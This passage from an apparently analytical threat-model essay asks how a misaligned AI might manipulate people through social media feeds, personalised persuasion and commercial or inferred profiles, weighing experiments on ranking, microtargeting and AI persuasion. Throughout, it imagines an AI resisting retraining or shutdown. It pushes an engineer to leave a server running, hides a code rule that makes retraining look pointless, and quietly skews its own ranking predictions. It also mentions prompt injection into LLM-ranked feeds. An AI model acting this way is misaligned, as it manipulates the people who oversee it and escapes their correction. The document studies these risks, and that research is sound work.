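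The system then predicts how likely the person is to respond to each candidate in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten actions, including retweeting a tweet, replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

Finally, the system combines these predictions into a score, which xAI describes in X's case as a weighted combination. In the simplest version, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Actions the company wants to encourage have positive weights, while actions such as hiding or reporting a post have negative ones.

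Suppose a feed assigns a weight of 1 to a like and −5 to hiding a post. The table shows what happens to three posts if the company raises the weight of a reply from 1 to 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of hiding it | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A question about local schools | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
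| An insult aimed at a politician | 2% | 5% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.47 |

With the lower weight, the photo comes first and the insult last. The higher weight reverses the order, although the posts and predictions are the same. The insult gains the most from this change because people are likely to argue with it.

Real weights can be much further apart. The newsletter article *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes a leaked file from Twitter's older system, in which a report had a weight of about −369 and a reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of 75. A 1 per cent chance of a report would therefore cancel out about a 5 per cent chance of such a reply.

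### Posting, changing the weights and doing the ranking

An AI could influence a feed by publishing posts that the recommender system ranks highly, by changing that system's weights or objective, or by being the system that scores the posts.

A misaligned AI would need only an account to post. If the ranking formula gives replies a high weight, the AI could write posts containing small mistakes that people are likely to correct. Publishing the formula makes this easier, a risk that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* acknowledges. But the AI would be competing with everyone else seeking attention, and it couldn't choose who saw its posts, so they might never reach a small, specific group such as the engineers about to retrain it.

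Changing a weight would affect everyone's feed, but only crudely. A higher weight for replies would show the engineers more arguments, but it wouldn't promote any particular message. An AI that could edit the code might add a rule for twelve accounts that gave extra points to any post that made retraining AI systems look pointless. A rule for so few people would hardly affect the company's statistics, though a colleague who read the code could find it.

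If the AI did the scoring itself, there might be no such rule to find. It could overstate the chance that an engineer would like a certain post. The company could check the AI's predictions against what users did, but rare exaggerations would be hard to spot. If the AI doubled a 5 per cent prediction for one post in every 10,000, its average prediction would rise by only 0.0005 percentage points.

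### Feeds that language models rank

X now ranks its main feed with a model derived from Grok. The company published the code in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). xAI says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from the system, which leaves outsiders with fewer explicit rules to inspect.

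X's ranking model uses the same kind of neural network as Grok, but xAI has adapted it to predict what users will do, so the shared design doesn't mean that a chatbot reads each post and decides who should see it. Nothing in the published description suggests that the model has aims of its own or could make a plan.

The risk would be greater with a general language model that reads and judges posts. Researchers have already built such feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o looked for posts that challenged political stereotypes, and the researchers' software added them to people's feeds. A misaligned model with that job could favour posts that served its own aims. Its judgements would be harder to check than predictions about likes because they would be matters of opinion.

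Such a feed might also be vulnerable to prompt injection, because anyone could hide instructions in a post telling the model to rate it highly. The platform could screen for such instructions, but it would have to check every post.

### An AI inside the company

A platform might have an AI agent maintain its ranking code. The agent could then propose a new weight and justify it with a true reason, such as a test in which people spent longer on the app. Platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, so another change wouldn't look strange.

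Like an agent that misuses its employer's advertising account, this one would already have access. It would also see the records of what each user had read, liked and lingered on. Its main obstacle would be the other people working on the system, who might ask why a change was necessary, test it themselves or reverse it.

An AI outside the company would have to break in. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had entered another company's systems during a security test. Keeping control of a feed would be harder than getting in, because the altered ranking would probably have to run unnoticed for weeks to change people's views, whereas an intruder who only wanted user records could leave as soon as it had copied them.

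### Whether a feed can learn to change its users

A recommender system might also manipulate people without any AI planning it. Many recommender systems learn from which posts get clicks. If a system's reward depends on clicks over a long period, it can get more of them either by finding posts that suit people or by changing people so that they are easier to please.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the second strategy user tampering. They studied reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for the results of its actions, including delayed results. In their account, a recommendation can affect a person's opinions, and those opinions affect what the person clicks on later. A program exploits user tampering when it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change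 anyone's preferences.

Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. A program that shows the user 30 left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks. Suppose also that seeing eight right-wing articles first would annoy the user enough to raise the click rate for left-wing articles to 70 per cent. Showing those eight and then 22 left-wing articles would get an average of 16.2 clicks, 0.8 from the right-wing articles and 15.4 from the left-wing ones. Rewarding the program only for the next click would not favour starting with the right-wing articles, but rewarding it for clicks across all 30 recommendations would.

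Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a program on five simulated users with preferences like these. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles for the next quarter and mainly left-wing articles for the remaining half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarise the centrist user, whose preferences it couldn't change.

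The researchers had built in the rule that opposing articles make people more partisan, though they based it on studies of real social media users. Their result therefore shows that a program can find and exploit a weakness that exists, but not how common such weaknesses are. A simple program that did not tamper earned similar rewards, so tampering brought little benefit, but the learning program still ended up tampering each time the researchers retrained it.

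Rewarding a program only for immediate success may not prevent this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, let programs give up half a point immediately to gain a full point in the next round. The programs were supposed to consider only the current round and so refuse the trade, and with ordinary training they almost always did. When the researchers trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the programs often accepted. Copies that had accepted earlier were scoring higher, so they were more likely to survive.

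The same training method had a similar effect in a simulated news service, where users' interests changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each copy between groups of users so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simpler tests but not in the news service. A company that tries many versions of its feed and keeps the ones with the best long-term results might also favor versions that change users' interests, even if each version predicts only the next click.

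In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues suggested looking for such effects before releasing a new system. A company would train a model on records of users' past choices, then use the model to compare how their preferences would develop under the new system and under random recommendations. In their simulation, a system trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one point. A system that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree.

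All of this evidence comes from simulated users. Meta and YouTube have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the conditions for user tampering may exist on real platforms. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Experiments on real feeds have instead mostly tested whether changing the ranking changes people's attitudes.

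### Experiments on real feeds

Ranking for engagement can favour hostile posts even if nobody intends it to. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users about every tweet. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. Its political tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

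A standard deviation measures how much individual tweets or people differ. For example, a rise of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 55th percentile. The effects Milli and colleagues found are therefore noticeable but not overwhelming. They are also immediate reactions to single tweets and don't show that anyone's views changed for long.

Larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found almost no lasting changes. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta on a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. They cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources in some users' feeds from about 54 to 36 per cent. This had no measurable effect on eight kinds of political attitude, and the researchers could rule out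 effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

In another of these experiments, Guess and colleagues showed people the newest posts first instead of using the algorithm's ranking. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), people then spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. A third experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Scimex, a science news service, reports that this more than halved the political news people saw and left them knowing less about current events, but didn't significantly affect polarisation.

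One explanation for these null results is that turning an algorithm off can't undo the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events, while those who switched the other way didn't change significantly.

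People who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists, and people who switched away from it kept following the accounts they had already found. An AI that controlled a feed for a few weeks might therefore have some influence after it lost control. But participants had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may also have differed in how easily their views changed. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

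A more targeted change did affect how people felt about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 people installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds. A language model scored political posts for hostility to opponents and to democratic norms. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved the most hostile posts down some feeds and added more of them to others for a week.

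People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder, although the extension had added only about 11 hostile posts a day. Both true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while using the feed, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

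In the largest of the newer experiments, Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last. They gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives promoted content such as news, constructive posts and posts that both parties might value. On average, they reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

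These experiments suggest that a company that judged changes to its feed only by engagement could unknowingly approve one that shifted its users' attitudes. In the week-long study, 74 per cent of people said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, and Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used it. In the longer study, people spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X.

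### A feed designed to change minds

These small effects may understate what an AI could do, because none of the experiments tested a feed designed to change minds over several years. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately reduced one-sided content because increasing it could have done harm. X's algorithm may have made people more conservative, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone designed it to. Piccardi and colleagues did add hostile posts, but they gave everyone in that group the same kind of material and stopped after a week. An AI could choose different posts for each person and keep adjusting them.

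Changing everyone's feed could also have effects that an experiment on a few thousand people would miss. If a platform rewarded a certain kind of post, people would write more posts of that kind, and users would hear the same views from their friends. For this reason, Stray and colleagues expected their alternatives to work better if a platform adopted them. Their extension also worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones.

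But more time may not produce a proportionally larger effect. Piccardi and colleagues measured a change of 2.1 degrees after a week. At that rate, six months would produce a change of about 55 degrees, more than half the scale, but Stray and colleagues found a change of 1.5 degrees after several months. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different feeds and measured slightly different things, but it gives no sign that small weekly effects keep adding up. Families, jobs and other sources of news also influence people, and a feed doesn't control those.

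The effect probably depends on the subject too. The experiment on X found changes in people's views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, but not in their party loyalty. An AI might want to influence opinions about a new law on AI, which could be easier to change because many people have barely thought about the subject. An average shift of 0.03 standard deviations would be useless for persuading one technician, but it could move the result of an evenly divided public vote by about one percentage point.

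Control of a feed would also let an AI study one person in a way that an advertiser can't. People in the week-long experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day, and each post is a chance to observe how someone reacts. Suppose the technician who dreads blame lingers on 30 per cent of stories about people who got into trouble at work, but only 10 per cent of other stories. To detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, the AI would need to show him about 60 stories of each kind, which would take less than two weeks at five of each a day.

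This would be much better evidence about him than a broker's score, but he might linger on those stories because he enjoys gossip or because his sister has just lost her job. The AI would also have to use what it had learned. It could use his feed to show him stories about employees who got into trouble for stopping a job too early, but not to ask him to leave a particular server running.

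## Whether targeting by profile makes messages more persuasive

In the earlier example, a story about a reprimand worked on a technician because he dreaded blame. The same story might have worked on most of his colleagues, since most people dislike being reprimanded. If so, the AI could have sent it to everyone without learning anything about him. The argument's third premise is that commercial information would make an AI more persuasive. Testing this means comparing a message matched to a person with the best message the AI could have sent without that information.

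### Three effects in one campaign

Suppose an AI wants 1,000 technicians to leave a server running. Without any message, 20 would do so. An ordinary request would raise the number to 50. The AI tries several versions of the request and finds one that would raise it to 70 if everyone received it. It then uses profiles to pick a version for each technician, and 75 leave the server running.

Matching requests to individual profiles accounted for only 5 of the 55 technicians whose behavior the campaign changed. Another 30 responded simply because they received a request, and 20 because the AI found a better request to send everyone.

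It is easy to overstate the effect of using profiles. Comparing matched messages with no message would attribute all 55 technicians to the profiles, and comparing them with the ordinary request would attribute 25. Comparing matched messages with deliberately mismatched ones can be just as misleading, because a mismatched message may do worse than an ordinary one.

Profiles can also help an AI choose whom to approach, as in the earlier example of a segment of technicians. This could be useful even if matching messages to profiles didn't make them more persuasive.

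Political campaigns already work hard to find the single message that works best across all voters. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. An AI could run similar tests without knowing much about any individual.

### Advertisements matched to personality

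The best-known evidence for matching messages to personality comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers ran three campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by their Likes instead. They used a database of personality tests to identify which Likes were typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", and of introverts, such as "Stargate".

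The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for a week. One advertisement for extraverts showed women dancing together, and one for introverts showed a woman alone with the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout", according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *How effective is psychological targeting in advertising* (2017). Both kinds of advertisement went to both audiences. The table shows the number of purchases per 100,000 people reached.

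| | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| Advertisements for extraverts | 8.1 | 14.4 |

Matz and colleagues reported that people were 1.54 times as likely to buy after seeing a matched advertisement as after a mismatched one. But a retailer without profiles would not mismatch its advertisements on purpose. It could test the advertisements for introverts and those for extraverts, then show everyone the introvert ones, which sold more overall. The researchers' figures imply that this would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people, compared with 15.1 from matching, an increase of about 11 per cent.

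Even this gain is uncertain, because the campaign produced only 390 purchases. It came entirely from the extraverted audience, and if both kinds of advertisement worked equally well on extraverts, a gap that large would still appear by chance nearly one time in ten. The advertisements for introverts sold about 20 per cent more than the others across both audiences, so choosing the better advertisement for everyone made more difference than matching did. The researchers did not include a comparison group without advertisements, so nobody knows how many of the 390 buyers would have bought something anyway.

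The second campaign promoted a crossword app to 84,176 people and led to 500 installations in twelve days. This time the researchers matched advertisements to openness, the tendency to prefer new things to familiar ones. Matched advertisements brought 1.31 times as many installations per person as mismatched ones. However, the advertisements for people low in openness did at least as well with both audiences as the advertisements for people high in openness, so the app's maker could have shown them to everyone without losing installations.

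The third campaign used a fairer comparison. It advertised a puzzle game to 534,250 people whose interests suggested they were introverted. A message about winding down after a hard day led to about 15 per cent more installations per person than the company's usual message about "intense action". The new message might have done better with any audience, although Matz and colleagues reported evidence that this didn't explain the whole difference.

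Facebook's delivery system makes all three results harder to interpret, because it may have picked different kinds of people for each advertisement, as in the earlier example of advertisements for odd jobs. Dean Eckles and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2018, and the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) calls it "divergent delivery".

Matz and colleagues found that their main results held after they accounted for age, but Facebook could have selected people by many other characteristics. This selection could have made the reported gain from matching larger or smaller than the true gain. For example, when Facebook showed the advertisements for extraverts to the introverted audience, it may have picked the least introverted people, which would have made the mismatched advertisements look better and hidden part of the benefit of matching.

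The researchers argued that richer profiles would work better, because they had classified each person by only a single Like. This is plausible, but it depends on the extra information revealing what persuades someone. The campaigns also involved small decisions, such as installing a game, and the researchers didn't check whether people's preferences later changed.

### Personalised messages written by AI

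Writing a separate advertisement for each person used to be expensive, but a language model can do it almost for free. In one study from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT used the personality scores of each of 297 people to write advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike shoes. The researchers compared these with generic advertisements that ChatGPT had also written, and they present the study as further evidence that personalised persuasion works. The comparison with generic advertisements is the right one for the third premise, but the scores came from a 30-question personality test the participants took. An AI that bought data from a broker would have much less reliable information.

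The four studies in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found small benefits from matching political advertisements to people's personalities. Microtargeting means showing people different messages based on their individual attributes. Using a simulation, the researchers estimated that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. That could matter in a close election, but participants had only rated how persuasive they found the advertisements, so the researchers had to assume that higher ratings would lead to changed minds.

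People's ratings may be a poor guide to what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the emotional language and apparent personality of an AI asking people to give to charity. These changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. This also limits what we can conclude from *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which found in three studies that warnings did not remove the advantage of matched advertisements. That result suggests that warning labels would offer weak protection, but the advantage itself may be small.

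In a 2025 study of debates, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that the information raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent. So if a human debater would have persuaded 30 people out of 100, GPT-4 would have persuaded about 44.

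However, the 81.2 per cent figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines the benefit of the information with any advantage GPT-4 had without it. Later experiments suggest that AI systems can have a large advantage over people even when they use the same approach with everyone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* also can't measure how much personalisation added, because everyone who read a persuasive message read a personalised one.

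### What Cambridge Analytica did with its data

Cambridge Analytica did something close to what a misaligned AI might do in this scenario. It bought commercial data about millions of American voters, combined it with predictions about their personalities, and used profiling to target advertisements. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed it had swayed voters by exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

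The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined Cambridge Analytica's computers and documents to work out what the company had done. Much of the company's data appeared to come from brokers, including Acxiom and Experian. The psychological data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic who had made a personality quiz app for Facebook. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their friends. Kogan used people's Likes to predict their personalities, and eventually supplied Cambridge Analytica with data on about 30 million American voters.

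The company used mostly standard methods and relied on freely available software. The ICO concluded that the company's predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data it had used to build its models. In internal messages, some staff doubted the results and worried about what the company's leaders were telling the public. The company claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration.

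The ICO couldn't determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, and it did not measure whether the company's advertisements changed anyone's mind. The case is therefore weak evidence for or against the third premise. It is better evidence for the second, because it shows that a private company could assemble such a database largely from things it could buy.

### Whether different people need different messages

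Matching messages to people's profiles can help only if people differ in which message works best on them. If one message moves everyone by five points and another by three, the sender should use the first for everyone, however much it knows about them. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) points out that such differences between people seem to be rare in politics. It cites Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, who concluded from 59 experiments that political advertisements have small effects regardless of the message, sender or receiver. *Does Microtargeting Work* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) also reports that political science has consistently found small, uniform effects.

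Ben Tappin and colleagues found in 2023 that targeted political messages could be more persuasive than sending everyone the same one, although the size of the advantage depended on the issue. But targeting by several facts about a person, such as their age, ideology and moral values, worked no better than targeting by one, according to MIT Sloan. If one fact provides most of the benefit, an AI may be able to get it from a public profile or by asking, without buying a detailed file from a data broker.

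Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether a language model could write more persuasive messages by using facts about the reader. They asked 8,587 Americans about themselves, then had GPT-4 write most of them a 200-word message on one of four political issues. Some messages used between one and nine correct facts about the reader, some used incorrect facts, and others used none. A comparison group read no message.

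| Message | Average increase in support for its position |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 percentage points |
| Tailored to correct facts | 4.83 percentage points |
| Tailored to incorrect facts | 3.12 percentage points |

The difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, though the generic message did clearly better on two of the issues. Tailoring messages to nine facts was no more effective than tailoring them to one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a single generic one, although the AI-written messages moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

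Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have had too crude an idea of what different groups believe. A message to a Democrat, for example, might have appealed to a stereotype that irritated the reader. If so, a better model could use the same profile more effectively. But they also suggest that the most persuasive arguments may work on almost everyone, in which case a better model would gain little from knowing about the reader.

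### Personalisation compared with other ways to persuade

The largest test used conversations instead of single messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss politics with 76,977 British adults. They tried personalising the conversations in three ways. In one, they gave the model the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. In another, they trained models on earlier conversations together with information about the people in them. In the third, a second model used information about the person to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive.

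Personalisation shifted people's opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, with a likely range of 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method in any of the studies added more than one point. These effects were small compared with those of other changes the researchers examined.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
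| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size | 3.50 |

A conversation with a model told only to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 points. Choosing the best general strategy added about 2.3 points, more than five times as much as personalisation did. Some strategies that rely on understanding the other person, such as reframing an argument to suit their moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

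The small gain is probably not due to poor information, because a person's own account of why they hold an opinion is more useful for changing it than almost anything a broker sells. The models may have used that information badly, and some models released since 2025 are much more capable. But based on these results, an AI would have little reason to buy a political profile, since a single instruction to use more facts would help it more.

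Newer research suggests that facts work so well for AI systems because the systems can produce many of them quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 claims and lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

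The researchers suggest this may be because making more claims gives the listener more chances to hear the one that matters to them. This would make a profile partly redundant. A human campaigner with time for three arguments needs to know which three to choose, but an AI that can make 37 doesn't. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so an AI that made things up would not necessarily be less convincing.

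Claude Opus 4.6 also outperformed professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate to Save the Children. It raised the share of a £1 bonus that people gave away by 21 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the fundraisers. The researchers had chosen one general strategy in advance for the AI to use with everyone, which was to tell people what their donation would achieve, so a misaligned AI might do well in a similar conversation without a profile.

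### The cost of getting someone wrong

Errors in a profile can make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared generic appeals for donations with appeals that an AI had personalised correctly or incorrectly. Correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals with the wrong personal details consistently did worst, perhaps because readers felt the message was meant for someone else.

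This is a serious problem for an AI that relies on brokers. Suppose using a correct detail about someone adds one point to a message's effect, the most that personalisation added in the 2025 conversations. Suppose also that using a wrong detail subtracts three points, roughly the gap Hackenburg and Margetts found between generic messages and incorrectly tailored ones. The AI would then need to be right more than three-quarters of the time for personalisation to help on average. Even in the most favourable study of Facebook Likes, predictions placed people on the correct side of average for a personality trait only about 70 per cent of the time.

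The three-point penalty may be too high, because part of it seems to come from tailoring itself. In the same experiment, even correctly tailored messages did slightly worse than generic ones. An AI could also limit the damage by tailoring messages only to the details it was surest of and sending everyone else the generic message. But it would then personalise fewer messages, which would reduce the average gain.

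### How long the effects last

Unlike someone making a single purchase, a technician who agrees to do a favour next month has to stay persuaded until then. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people in the 2026 study again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people another bonus about four and a half months later.

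Advertisements may sometimes have more lasting effects. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy* reports on 48 tests of social media advertisements about subjects such as climate change and election fraud. In the climate tests, people who saw the advertisements still answered questions differently from a comparison group up to 229 days later. But these were quasi-experiments, which give weaker evidence than fully randomised ones because the groups may have differed from the start. The advertisements worked about equally well whichever kind of appeal they used.

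None of these figures shows whether the effect of a personalised message lasts longer than that of a generic one. If the extra 0.43 points from personalisation faded at the same rate as the AI's overall effect in the 2026 study, only about 0.06 points would remain after several months.

### What a changed choice would cost

Even a small gain could be worthwhile if profiles are cheap. Suppose an AI wants people to apply for odd jobs in data centres, and compares the best generic advertisement with advertisements matched to each person's profile. The example rests on three assumptions:

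- Showing an advertisement to 1,000 people costs $6.
- The generic advertisement persuades 1 in every 1,000 people to apply who would not have applied otherwise.
- Data from a broker adds $2.53 for every 1,000 people, which is the difference Neumann and colleagues estimated between the cost of targeted and untargeted banner advertisements.

The table uses different values for how much matching increases the advertisement's effect. The 5 per cent figure is close to what personalisation added in the 2025 conversations. The 11 and 54 per cent figures come from the beauty campaign. The first compares matched advertisements with the better single set, and the second compares them with mismatched ones.

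| Gain from matching | Cost per extra applicant if the profiles are free | Cost per extra applicant with broker data |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | $6.00 | Not needed |
| 5% | $5.71 | $8.12 |
| 11% | $5.41 | $7.68 |
| 54% | $3.90 | $5.54 |

At these prices, broker data pays for itself only if matching increases the effect by more than 42 per cent. None of the fair comparisons above found a gain close to that. The conclusion would be different for more expensive advertisements. If reaching 1,000 people cost $40, the data would pay for itself with a gain of just over 6 per cent.

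The column for free profiles better describes an advertiser who uses Facebook's own data. In the beauty campaign, matching cost about £8.06 per purchase, while showing the advertisements for introverts to everyone would have cost about £8.91. The assumption that the generic advertisement persuades 1 person in 1,000 doesn't affect which option is cheaper, because if it persuaded half as many people, every cost in the table would double.

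For an AI with a large audience, a gain of 11 per cent has the same effect as an 11 per cent larger budget. With $600, it could get 100 extra applicants from the generic advertisement, or 111 by matching advertisements to people's profiles if the profiles were free. It could also get the additional 11 by spending another $66 on the generic advertisement. An AI that has already found everyone who could help it can't make up the difference by spending more, because there is nobody else to show the advertisement to.

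### Repeated contact, weaknesses and live feedback

The experiments leave out some of the conditions most relevant to a misaligned AI. Most tested one message or one conversation between strangers, whereas an AI might be in contact with a technician for months. The 2026 study lists the effect of repeated conversations as an open question and notes that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

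Suppose an AI talks to someone once a month, each conversation moves the person's opinion by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated change survives until the next conversation. The total change would be 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it would never exceed 17. Further repetition would then mostly maintain the effect. But later conversations might have larger effects than the first if the person came to trust the AI, and a profile might help the AI earn that trust. The person could also get bored or suspicious, which would make later conversations less effective.

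The experiments also mostly test whether messages change opinions, purchases and donations, not whether they can exploit personal weaknesses. Learning that someone is a Democrat is very different from learning that he dreads blame, and a message that changes someone's view of sanctions on China may not get him to break a rule at work. Matz and colleagues raise the possibility of aiming casino advertisements at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling. Profiles might be much more powerful there, because the trait is closely connected to the harmful choice, but researchers have good ethical reasons not to test this.

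Average results could hide such effects. If matching moved 20 technicians out of 1,000 by 50 points and had no effect on the rest, the average gain would be only one point. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* found that campaigns designed to discourage particular people from voting probably reduced turnout, and it warns that research on social media often looks at averages and neglects differences between groups. Discouraging someone from acting may also be easier than changing their opinion, and a server keeps running if the technician does nothing.

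However, an AI can exploit a rare weakness only if it can find the people who have it, and commercial profiles are bad at identifying them. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages persuaded people over 45 more than younger people, but they found no difference by gender, education, religion or party. These categories are much broader than a fear of blame, so the result doesn't rule out stronger effects on people with a particular fear.

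Finally, an AI could adjust its messages to how a person responds. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive at each point. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of some openly available models, but only about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial ones. However, the model had learned from conversations with other people, and it didn't follow any one person long enough to learn what worked on them. *Sensed but Not Told* studies a more intrusive method, in which an AI adapts to a person's physiological signals without telling them. Methods like these could make an AI more persuasive, but they rely on the person's own reactions, which a broker's file doesn't contain.

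## Whether an AI could build better profiles itself

An AI has less reason to use a data broker's ready-made profiles if it can easily build its own. Language models have become good at building profiles from what people write online and tell chatbots.

### Inferring facts from ordinary writing

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. From this, GPT-4 worked out that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

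To test this more widely, the researchers collected 5,814 comments written by 520 Reddit users between 2012 and early 2016. They read the comments and noted whatever they could work out about each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then asked nine language models to guess the same facts. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8 per cent for sex to 62.5 per cent for income. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers.

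The researchers had no separate record of who these people were, so the score measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. They counted only the answers they were fairly sure of, which came to 1,066 out of a possible 4,160. The comments revealed too little for the rest, even though the researchers had chosen forums where people tend to discuss themselves. They found a likely occupation for only 79 of the 520 users, so an AI looking for data-centre technicians this way would miss most of them.

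Later systems need less human help. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* describes one that collects and analyses people's Reddit and Twitter posts by itself. But *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of such research, warns that most studies use tidy data chosen because it contains sensitive information, while ordinary posts are noisy and often irrelevant. The studies also typically look for a fixed list of facts, such as age and location, which wouldn't include something like a technician's dread of blame.

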